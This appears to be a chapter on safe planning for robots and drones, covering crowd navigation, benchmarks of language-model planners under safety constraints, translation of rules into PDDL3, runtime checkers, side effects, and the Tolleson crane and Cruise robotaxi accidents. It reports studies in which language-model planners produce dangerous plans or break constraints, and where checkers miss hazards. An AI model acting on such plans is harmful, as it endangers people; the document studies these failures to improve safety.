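Uncertainty is one reason a planner may find no safe path through a crowd. If the predicted position of a pedestrian has a standard deviation of 2 metres, the 6.6-metre margin from the earlier example applies on both sides, so one person blocks a corridor 13 metres wide. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem if the planner ignored cooperation. If four people walk towards a 60-centimetre-wide robot side by side, with gaps of half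 a metre, the robot can't pass unless they change their paths. In reality, two of them will each move aside a little to make room.

The remedy is to predict the people and the robot together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, do this with interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths. If *f*₀ is the robot's path and *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the paths of *n* people, the model has the form

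$$p(f_0,\dots,f_n) \propto \psi(f_0,\dots,f_n)\prod_{i=0}^{n} p(f_i)$$

Each *p*(*f*ᵢ) describes where one person, or the robot, would probably go alone. The factor ψ is close to 1 if everyone keeps apart and close to 0 if any two come too close. In the most likely combination of paths, everyone therefore adjusts slightly, and the robot follows its path from that combination.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested an extended version of the model in 488 runs among real crowds. They concluded that a model of cooperation is critical for moving through dense crowds safely and efficiently.

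Other methods rely less on people giving way. *Frozone* (2020) predicts which pedestrians could make the robot freeze and steers it away from the area where this would happen. It is designed for crowds of up to one person per square metre. In denser crowds, according to the paper, freezing is hard to avoid completely unless people cooperate. In *Following Is All You Need* (2025), the robot chooses a person heading the same way and follows them. It got through a 150-metre university corridor with over 40 encounters, switching to a new leader when the old one slowed down.

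The most recent tests are encouraging but small. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot crossed a busy science museum 20 times without freezing or hitting anyone. But a supervisor held its handle throughout, and visitors may give way more readily to a person than to a robot. Even if the trials were independent, 20 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) reports a 95% success rate in a simulated office, compared with 75% for the best competing method. The robot also worked in a subway station, a shopping mall and an outdoor gym where people often blocked its path. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a paper on guide robots for blind people, calls freezing an ongoing challenge and explores giving the user some control over the robot.

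A planner that relies on people moving aside takes a new risk, because they may not. At walking pace, the robot can still stop at the last moment. The aircraft that collided over Überlingen were approaching each other at more than 360 metres per second, which left no time to find out whether the other crew would give way. In the air, cooperation has to come from a rule both sides already know or a message that reaches both in time.

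## How well do language models plan within safety constraints?

Most planners need a formal description of the problem, but a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can work from ordinary English. An operator could type "Take this parcel to E2, but stay out of C2 and keep away from the other drone." The model would write a list of actions, such as `fly(A2, B2)`, and another program would turn the list into commands for the drone.

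A symbolic planner works out the state that follows each action it considers. A language model may write out states as it reasons, but nothing forces it to get them right. Its list can include an impossible action, break a rule or miss the goal. Engineers have three main ways to constrain it, which they can also combine:

- **Rules in the prompt.** The operator gives the model the rules along with the task and relies on it to follow them.
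- **Translation.** The model turns the rules into a formal language such as PDDL3, and an ordinary planner finds the plan.
- **A separate checker.** A program tests each proposed action before the drone carries it out, as a runtime monitor does. In their survey of drone research, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence*, place the language model in a "brain" layer and such guardrails in a separate "harness" layer.

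### Planning without safety rules

Early language models were very poor planners, but the best models now compete with specialised software. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains and checked every answer with the validator VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none of them and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, added in a later revision, solved 245, while the best of three classical planners solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. When they replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

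Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of these problems, even though they had no safety constraints. When a language model fails, it can return a wrong plan that looks correct, whereas a sound classical planner returns no plan. The language models also used far more computing power and energy.

### LexiCon

Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, tested what happens when the prompt also contains constraints. Their benchmark, LexiCon, generates its own problems:

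1. It creates a problem without constraints and finds the shortest plan with the planner SymK.
2. It adds constraints that this plan breaks, and rejects any that conflict with or repeat earlier ones.
3. It compiles the constraints into the problem with LiftedTCORE and runs SymK again. This confirms that a valid plan exists and gives the length of the shortest one.
4. It translates the problem into English by filling in templates.

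In one example, an agent has to reach a red ball, which takes four actions without constraints. The constraints require it to keep a green door locked, visit room 1, and make sure that a purple box is in room 3 during that visit or later. With these constraints, the shortest plan has 14 actions.

LexiCon simulates each model's plan on the compiled problem and labels the plan invalid, valid but longer than necessary, or optimal. The evaluation covered five models that reason at length before answering: GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also covered four models without this ability, including GPT-4.1, which typically failed to find any valid plan once a problem had more than one constraint.

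The reasoning models did well with few constraints, then got much worse. These are the results for o3 in Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks:

| Number of constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved with an optimal plan | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

A safe plan doesn't have to be the shortest, so these figures understate how often o3 found an acceptable plan. But with ten constraints, most of the models found no valid plan of any length for most problems. Each percentage comes from only 30 problems, so the 0% result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%.

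Plan length may also explain part of the fall. Each added constraint tends to lengthen the shortest plan, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. In the example with the red ball, o3 tried to pick up a box it wasn't facing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to drop an object in front of a door. Only DeepSeek R1's plan failed because it ignored a constraint.

LexiCon is also lenient about spelling and format. If a model writes an action that doesn't exist, the verifier replaces it with the real action whose text is most similar. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it did this for 96% of Claude's plans for problems with ten constraints. The substitution is reasonable in a benchmark but would be dangerous on a drone, since "C1" and "C2" differ by a single character.

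### Models from 2026

Newer models have not removed the problem. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 200 planning tasks with PDDL3 constraints, some in formal notation and some in English. They also trained three much smaller models on similar tasks, using a formal verifier to score the models' plans. The table includes the best of the three, Qwen3-14B:

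| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3-14B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 26.5% | 31.0% | 76.0% |
| Misses the goal | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Breaks a safety constraint | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Includes an impossible action | 73.0% | 55.5% | 22.0% |
| Uses an unreadable format or undefined names | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.5% |

The row for safety constraints overstates how well the models did, because the verifier stops at the first kind of error it finds and so never checks the safety of a plan that contains an impossible action. Only 54 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 200 plans reached the safety test, and one of those failed.

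The models also had to write their plans without any intermediate reasoning. That probably explains much of the gap between these results and Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and GPT-5.6 Sol might do much better if it could reason first. The trained models had practiced in the same four domains as the test, so their results don't show how they would handle an unfamiliar task.

A model trained only on ordinary plans can learn to reach goals while breaking safety constraints. Xu and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on ordinary plans and another on problems where a constraint ruled out the original plan. The first copy reached the goal in 35 tests but broke a constraint in 28 of them. The second reached the goal in 119 tests and broke a constraint in one of them.

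Some planning skills may be harder to improve than others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller open models on 1,040 questions about planning. Using larger models and longer reasoning improved results on checking single actions and their immediate effects, but hardly helped with working out which states an agent can still reach. A planner needs to work this out to recognise a trap, such as a corridor whose only exit leads through a closed zone. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to the best current systems.

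### Asimov's laws as instructions

Rules such as "do no harm" lack the precision of LexiCon's constraints. In *TrustAgent*, Hua, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave language-model agents a "constitution" that began with Asimov's three laws and his later rule against harming humanity. They reported that the laws are too abstract to guide a decision in a specific situation, and that people interpret words such as "harm" and "humanity" in many ways, so an agent may apply the laws inconsistently.

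TrustAgent uses concrete safety rules for five domains, such as "Never return unused chemicals to the original container." Before each step, it finds the five most relevant rules and puts them in the agent's prompt. Another language model, GPT-4, then acts as an inspector and compares the proposed action with the rules. If it finds a violation, it explains the problem and sends the action back for revision. If the agent keeps making the same mistake, the process stops.

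The researchers tested the combination of safety rules in the prompt and an inspector on 70 tasks, scoring safety from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (certainly no risk). The average score rose from 2.15 to 2.56 for GPT-4 and from 1.22 to 2.02 for GPT-3.5. In the medical tasks, the rules alone brought GPT-4 to 2.94 but GPT-3.5 to only 1.75. The inspector alone brought GPT-3.5 to 2.04, so weaker models seem to benefit more from an inspector.

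This is weak evidence of real safety, because GPT-4 also simulated the tools and graded the results. If GPT-4 doesn't recognise a danger, both the inspector and the grader will miss it. The researchers also concluded that safety did not make the agents less helpful. That is true of GPT-4's average helpfulness score, but its score on household tasks fell from 1.90 to 1.24.

*EvoPlan* (2026) treats constitutions and measurable constraints as separate layers. A constitution can help determine whether a task is appropriate, but the robot's motion must still stay within concrete limits.

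### Dangers that nobody mentions

People rarely list every danger when they give an instruction. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* tests whether models can identify dangers that the instructions don't mention. Its benchmark for robots, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks covering physical harm and breaches of social norms. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal, but the safe plan is to put it in a drawer. The model has the information that a child is near the table, but the prompt doesn't include a warning that this makes the table dangerous.

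The researchers tested 23 models in this way. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest, but almost one in five of its workable plans still triggered a danger. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's workable plans did so.

To separate safety awareness from planning skill, the researchers also simulated each plan as if all its actions were possible and checked whether it triggered a danger. From the smallest to the largest Llama model, the share of workable plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the share that avoided danger rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. The largest model completed more tasks safely mainly because it was better at producing workable plans.

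The main test used 1,044 tasks chosen because other models had done poorly on them, so the failure rates would be lower on the whole benchmark. But real situations contain more distractions, and when the researchers added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, the share completed safely fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They ran the proprietary models in November 2025, and newer ones may plan more safely.

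GPT-5.6 Sol broke a stated constraint in only one of its 54 executable plans, while the models in DESPITE often overlooked unstated dangers. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast is still a reason for operators to write down even rules that seem obvious.

### Translating the rules

Translation uses the language model to interpret English, which it does best, and leaves the search to a planner that can guarantee its results. For example, *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) shows how to write the rule "no block may ever sit on a fragile block" as a PDDL3 constraint. A planner that supports PDDL3 will then return only plans that satisfy the constraint.

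The guarantee covers the formula, which may not match what the operator meant. Suppose the operator says "stay out of C2" and the model writes sometime(¬at(drone, C2)) instead of always(¬at(drone, C2)). The drone starts at A2, so the formula is already true in the first state, and the planner can choose the direct route through C2. A validator that uses the same formula will approve the plan.

A language model can also introduce a loophole when it writes a planning problem. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes a system that uses several language-model agents to write these problems. One agent has instructions to remove shortcuts such as optional penalty payments "that allow violations after the fact". Such a loophole would let a drone fly through the closed zone as long as it paid a fine afterwards.

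Feedback from a planner catches some mistakes. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this feedback substantially improved translations in thirteen domains, measured by how often the planner succeeded and how well the plans agreed with reference plans. Planner success alone can't reveal a missing rule, because a problem with fewer rules is usually easier to solve. Agreement with a reference plan is a better test if the reference plan had to obey the rule.

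Engineers can also test a translation with a plan that should fail. Before using a constraint for training, Xu and colleagues confirmed that it made the verifier reject the original plan. The same test would expose the mistake about C2, because a flight straight through the zone satisfies the faulty formula.

In one robot-arm experiment, a vision-language model translated photographs and written safety rules into PDDL3. A trained planner then attempted 30 block-stacking tasks. A verifier accepted 19 plans, and the arm completed 14 of them. The other five failed because the arm placed a block imprecisely or couldn't reach high enough. The results don't show how often the translation was wrong.

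### A geometric check on a drone

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) puts a separate checker between a language model and a drone's autopilot. The model receives the operator's request, the drone's state and a list of detected objects, and returns a complete plan in a single response. For "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters", the plan is `takeoff(5)` followed by `forward(3)`.

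The checker tests each movement command against a permitted range of heights and a keep-in geofence around the take-off point. It handles violations in two ways:

- If a target height is outside the range, the checker **clamps** it, meaning that it replaces the height with the nearest permitted one.
- If a command would take the drone outside the geofence, the checker **aborts** it and reports the failure to the language model. The model then writes a new plan from up-to-date information, but it can do this only a limited number of times.

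Clamping can create a new danger. Suppose the operator wants the drone to climb to 150 metres and fly over a 130-metre tower, but the checker lowers the target to the upper limit of 120 metres. The model writes a new plan only after an action fails, and a clamped climb counts as a success, so the next command could send the drone into the tower. It would be safer to report the change to the model before the drone continues.

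Uysal and colleagues ran PEACE in simulation with 108 requests, eight of which tested safety violations. They describe the work as preliminary and do not report how often the drone completed its task or how often the checker intervened. They observed that plans were most reliable when the request contained exact distances or coordinates. In missions with several steps, one undetected failure could ruin the rest.

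A similar check has worked on a real drone, though a single demonstration can't measure its reliability. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a flight inside a cage in which the software rejected a target 30 metres outside the geofence. The drone held its position and later landed normally. A safety pilot could also switch off the motors by radio, without going through the language model or the software that checked its commands.

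A height range and a geofence around the take-off point miss many hazards. If the geofence surrounds the whole town in the delivery example, these checks would not prevent any of the following:

- a flight through the closed zone at C2, which lies inside the outer boundary
- a loss of separation from the second drone
- a collision with a building, tree or power line at a permitted height
- a parcel dropped on someone's head
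- a flight that leaves too little battery power to return
- a breach of the geofence when the drone's own position estimate is wrong.

PEACE also has trouble when the scene changes. Its plan depends on what the drone saw beforehand, so it can respond to a new obstacle only after an action fails, and replanning takes time. On a small computer suitable for a robot, the models that Xu and colleagues trained typically took 16 to 22 seconds per plan. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 160 to 220 metres in that time, so it needs a faster system to avoid obstacles.

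### Where a wrong rule can hide

Each way of constraining a language model offers a different guarantee and can hide a different mistake:

| Method | What it guarantees | Where a misunderstood rule can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Nothing | In the model's interpretation, which it may never write down |
| Translation | Every plan satisfies the formula, if the planner is sound and its model of the world is right | In the formula, which both the planner and the validator may use |
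| Separate checker | No command that fails the test reaches the autopilot | In a test that is too lenient or covers the wrong hazard |

A language model can also serve as the checker, as in TrustAgent, but the guarantee in the last row then covers only violations that the model detects.

Mistakes that make a rule too strict are easier to find than those that make it too lenient. If a translation closes all of column C, the planner reports that no plan exists, and if a checker's geofence is too small, the drone keeps rejecting legitimate commands. A rule that is too lenient doesn't cause these failures, so the mistake may go unnoticed until a drone flies into a prohibited area.

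Combining the methods helps only if they don't make the same mistake. If one language model translates "stay out of C2" into a formula for both the planner and the checker, an error in that formula can go undetected. An engineer can avoid this by entering the closed zone's coordinates into the checker directly from the official map.

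## Why can a plan that meets every constraint still cause harm?

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point out in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that a plan is valid in the real world only if the model's states, actions and starting state match the world closely enough. For example, copying the coordinates of C2 from the official map keeps the delivery drone out of C2, but it does not stop the drone from hitting a crane that went up after the map was made.

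For a constraint to prevent a particular harm, three things have to be true. Suppose the drone takes the southern route and a validator has approved its plan:

| What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Someone has stated a constraint against the harm | The map shows the playground under C1, but nobody wrote a rule about it. The drone flies low over the children. |
| The model includes the facts that the constraint needs | The model records only that the parcel ends up at E2. The drone drops it through the roof of a greenhouse, which no rule could forbid because the model has no greenhouses. |
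| The agent's information about the current state is correct | A rule forbids flying into obstacles, but the drone's map is a day old and doesn't show a new crane at D1. |

The validator was correct in all of these cases, because each plan satisfies every constraint in the model. The playground case needs only another rule, but the greenhouse case needs a more detailed model and the crane case needs newer information.

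### Effects missing from the model

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* that every model of a real environment is incomplete. Designers include what the task needs and tend to leave out what seems unrelated to it. In their main example, a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The model includes how long each push takes but not that pushing the box over a rug dirties the rug, so the robot takes the fastest route, which crosses the rug.

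A negative side effect can be defined as an undesired effect that the agent's model leaves out. A planner that minimises side effects by counting changed facts can't avoid this kind, because it doesn't predict them. Let *N*(ζ, *E*) be the probability that the side effect occurs when the agent follows the trajectory ζ in the environment *E*. The environment matters because pushing a box across a rug can damage the rug, while the same pushes do no damage on a bare floor. A side effect is *avoidable* if the agent can complete its task in a way that keeps *N* at zero on every trajectory that could result. The agent usually doesn't know *N*, so it can't tell whether a side effect is avoidable.

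Engineers also leave effects out on purpose, to make planning faster. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot on a pavement next to a street. The robot has a 10% chance of sliding into the street when it moves fast and a 2% chance when it moves slowly. If the planner considers only the most likely result of each action, the robot never slides in the model. If it slides while carrying out the plan, it has no planned action for its new position and has to work one out in the street.

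One planner keeps all the possible results of an action near risky places and uses a simplified model elsewhere. In tests, it used the full model wherever the estimated chance of reaching a risky state was at least 25%. This reportedly greatly reduced replanning in risky states without slowing the planner down. The threshold can still miss risk that builds up over several moves. One fast move with a 10% chance of sliding falls below it, but three in a row would exceed it, with a combined chance of 27%.

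### Models learned from data

In the past, the same person often wrote both the planning model and the goal. Klassen and colleagues think this gave some protection, because someone who has to describe a room in detail may notice a vase in the robot's way. If a program learns the model from data, the person who sets the goal may never think about the vase.

A plan can meet every stated constraint and still cause harm if the constraints don't capture what the user wants. The user may not know that the model includes a fact for whether a vase is broken, and so may not mention it in the goal. The user may also misunderstand what a fact covers. For example, someone might tell a cleaning robot to throw away everything on the floor that the model labels `small`, thinking of crumbs, when the learned label also covers earrings. People without training may expect the planner to follow ordinary social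 norms, such as not injuring anyone, without being told.

An error in the learned effects is worse because even a correct rule can fail. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can brush past the vase without knocking it over, the planner will accept that route despite a rule against breaking vases.

Learned models could also make planning safer. A large model may contain thousands of facts that no designer would have written by hand, and a planner can use them to detect changes the user didn't ask for. But this works only if the learning program keeps facts unrelated to the current goal.

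Klassen and colleagues make this case in a position paper without experiments, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. They point out that standard planning benchmarks assume the model and the goal are complete, so a high score can't show how well a constraint-based planner works when a fact or a rule is missing.

### Harms that depend on history

Some harms come from repeating an action rather than from any single instance of it. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that splashes through puddles at speed. Its owner may tolerate this occasionally but not all the time. The car's state includes its position and speed but not how many times it has splashed through a puddle, so a check on single states gives the same result for the first splash and the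 twentieth.

In one version of the example, a mild side effect occurs if the car spends more than 25% of its trip driving fast through puddles. These are three possible trips:

| Trip | Steps | Fast steps through puddles | Share | Side effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 20% | No |
| B | 20 | 6 | 30% | Yes |
| C | 30 | 6 | 20% | No |

Trips B and C contain the same number of splashes, so a fixed penalty for each splash would give them the same total, and the planner has to consider the whole trip to tell them apart. Trip C also shows a weakness in this rule, because the car can obey it by taking a longer route while splashing just as much water.

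If an engineer knows the rule in advance, a compiler can add facts that track the history, as it did for the drone's inspection at D1. But people often discover a side effect only after the system is in use. Srivastava and colleagues therefore have the program learn what to track. It learns a *finite state controller* from a set of complete trips, each labelled with the severity of its side effects. The controller is a small machine that moves between a few nodes during a trip and outputs a severity at the end.

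The planner tracks the controller's current node and the state of the world. It searches for the highest reward while limiting both the reward it gives up and the expected frequency of each kind of side effect. Because the limit on side effects applies to an average, a plan that meets it can still cause harm on individual trips.

The researchers report that their method did better than the earlier method by Saisubramanian and colleagues in two test domains. The new method still needs a person to list the features the controller can use, such as puddles and nearby pedestrians. If people mind the splashing only in winter and the list omits the season, the labels will look inconsistent and the controller can't learn the real rule.

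### The crane in Arizona

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, wrote a factual narrative for each drone. An independent research site reproduces them as NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). They give this sequence of events:

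| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a site about 1.25 miles from the drones' base. |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the surrounding area and find nothing that would interfere with flights. |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers put up the crane. |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane. |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the base. |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane. |

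Amazon's crews normally scanned the area in the morning and again at about midday, so the crane stood for almost two hours between scans before the first drone reached it.

Outdated information may have contributed to the collisions. The scan found no obstruction at 06:58, but its result was out of date an hour later. In its narratives, the NTSB does not attribute the collisions to this or give a probable cause. It also doesn't say whether the drones should have detected the crane with their own sensors. The heights are unclear too. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the crane reached about 197 feet, but that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet.

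The drone in the second collision took off seven minutes after the first one had crashed, so a rule that stopped all departures after the loss of a drone might have kept it on the ground. It is unclear from the narratives whether Amazon had such a rule or when its staff learned of the first crash.

Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*, reports that Amazon paused deliveries in Arizona for a day and carried out an internal review. The review found no fault in the system, and Amazon added visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. The review's finding could be correct even though Amazon added inspections, because a planner can work exactly as designed and still send a drone into a crane that it has no information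 about.

### The robotaxi in San Francisco

Investigators have published more about an accident on 2 October 2023, although the source is less independent. In January 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) submitted a technical analysis to California's Public Utilities Commission. The engineering firm Exponent wrote it, but Cruise had hired Exponent and supplied the data, and the public version is redacted (Koopman, 2024).

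A human driver hit a pedestrian with a Nissan and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting her. It started braking 0.25 seconds before the impact, but to miss her completely it would have had to start 0.78 seconds before, just as she landed in its lane. But Exponent listed the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

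The car then came to a stop, but less than a tenth of a second later it moved off again. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. After a frontal collision it should have made an emergency stop, but its software had recorded a side collision, for which the response was to pull over in the outermost lane. Exponent traced the movement to two pieces of wrong information:

- **The pedestrian's position.** She was on the ground in front of the car, where its laser sensors could see only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car. Exponent calls the resulting error about the type of collision the root cause.
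- **The edge of the lane.** The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there. A mislabelled lane edge in its map made the software reject that position, which Exponent calls a contributing factor.

The software never recognized that a person was under the car. It stopped the car because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which it treated as a malfunction.

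According to Exponent, the software followed its rule but applied it to wrong data about the pedestrian's location. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed the response, because the software already treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as if it were a person.

The design of the rule also mattered, although Exponent doesn't list it as a cause. Under the rule, whether the car stopped or drove on depended on the location of the impact, which was hard to determine with a person lying so close to the car. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. A rule to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person would not have required the pedestrian's exact position or the map, but it would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a harmless bump.

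### Asking people what may change

A planner can find some missing rules by asking about them. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method that Zhang, Durfee and Singh published in 2018 for agents that don't know which changes people mind. Suppose a household robot has to take a box to the next room. It doesn't know whether it may open the door, move a chair or dirty the rug:

1. The robot first "locks" all three features, meaning that it looks for a plan that changes none of them. If it finds one, it carries it out without asking anything.
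2. If the door is closed, no such plan exists. The robot then chooses a limited number of questions that minimise its regret, which is the possible loss from having asked about the wrong features.
3. The person says that it may open the door. The robot unlocks that feature and plans again.

In 2020 the same researchers added a way to check whether a side effect is unavoidable, in which case the robot stops. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that stopping is unsuitable when the user wants the robot to finish the job with as little damage as possible. They are probably right if the damage is only a dirty rug, but stopping is usually the better default when someone could be injured.

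The method prohibits anything that nobody has explicitly allowed, so an unstated rule does no harm as long as the model includes the relevant feature. That condition is the method's main limit, because the robot can't ask about the rug if its model doesn't include whether the rug is clean. The method also wouldn't have helped in Tolleson, where people already knew that drones should not hit cranes.

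Klassen and colleagues point to an approach by Nguyen and colleagues (2012) that could catch some of these missing facts. The planner produces several plans and lets the user choose one. A user who sees that one route goes over the rug can reject it, even if the model doesn't represent whether the rug is dirty. But this takes more of the user's time and works only if the user notices the problem.

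### Learning from feedback

Saisubramanian and colleagues let the agent learn about side effects after people have started using it. The agent collects feedback, trains a program to predict the penalty for each action, and plans again using these predictions. They tested the method in two simulated worlds, the room with the box and a driving task with puddles, each on a grid of 15 by 15 cells. These were the results for avoidable side effects:

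| Type of feedback | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | Watches the agent and replaces each unacceptable action | Efficient, with few samples needed |
| Exact penalties | Gives the penalty for randomly chosen actions | Large reduction in harm after 500 samples |
| Strict approval | Rejects every randomly chosen action that does any harm | Large reduction in harm after 500 samples |
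| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions that do severe harm | Less effective, because the agent doesn't learn about mild harm |
| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task several times | Harm didn't always fall, even with more demonstrations |

The most efficient type is also the most demanding, since someone has to watch the agent all the time. As in GILA, demonstrations don't cover situations that the expert never entered.

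The agent also needs to know how much worse it may do its job to avoid a side effect. This allowance is called the *slack*. To find the smallest slack that avoids the harm completely, the program solves the problem twice, once with all actions and once without the harmful ones. If *V* is the best expected reward in the first case and *V̂* in the second, the slack is

$$\delta = |V - \hat V|$$

If a robot needs 10 seconds to push a box over a rug and 14 to go around it, going around requires 4 seconds of slack. If the only way around takes 100 seconds, the user may prefer to allow less slack than the detour requires and accept a dirty rug.

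The task therefore comes first, and the agent avoids harm only within the slack allowed on the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit the method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, so it cannot replace a hard constraint on separation. The agent also has to cause a harm at least once to learn to avoid it, unless people can foresee the harm or reproduce it in a simulator.

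The experiment is also easier than the problem that motivates it, because the robot's state already included the type of surface under the box. The robot only had to learn which surfaces carried a penalty. If the state had not included the surface type, the robot could not have learned from feedback where the rug was.

### Changing or restricting the surroundings

Another option is to roll up the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*. The robot shares examples of its planned routes with a helper, usually a person, who makes small changes to the room so that those routes do less damage. The robot needs no information about rugs, and the helper can even remove a side effect that the robot could not have avoided. Amazon similarly covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare and improve its robots' performance.

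A drone company can restrict where and when its drones fly, although it can't remove a crane from somebody else's building site. In Tolleson, it could have required a scan within the previous hour. That would have meant a scan by 08:58 at the latest, about an hour after the crane went up and 51 minutes before the first collision. It could also have flown the drones well above the crane's maximum height of about 301 feet. They would then have cleared the crane even if nobody knew it was there, but they would have flown closer to crewed aircraft. The NTSB narratives recommend neither measure, and no experiment here shows how many collisions either would prevent.

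Regulators can impose the strictest limit by halting a service entirely. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, which ended the service in the state and so prevented further accidents of this kind there.

A less drastic limit works only if the operator can tell when it applies. "Fly only where there are no new obstacles" requires the information that was missing in Tolleson. "Fly only if the last scan is less than an hour old" is much easier to enforce because the operator only has to check the scan's age, although a crane can still go up within that hour.
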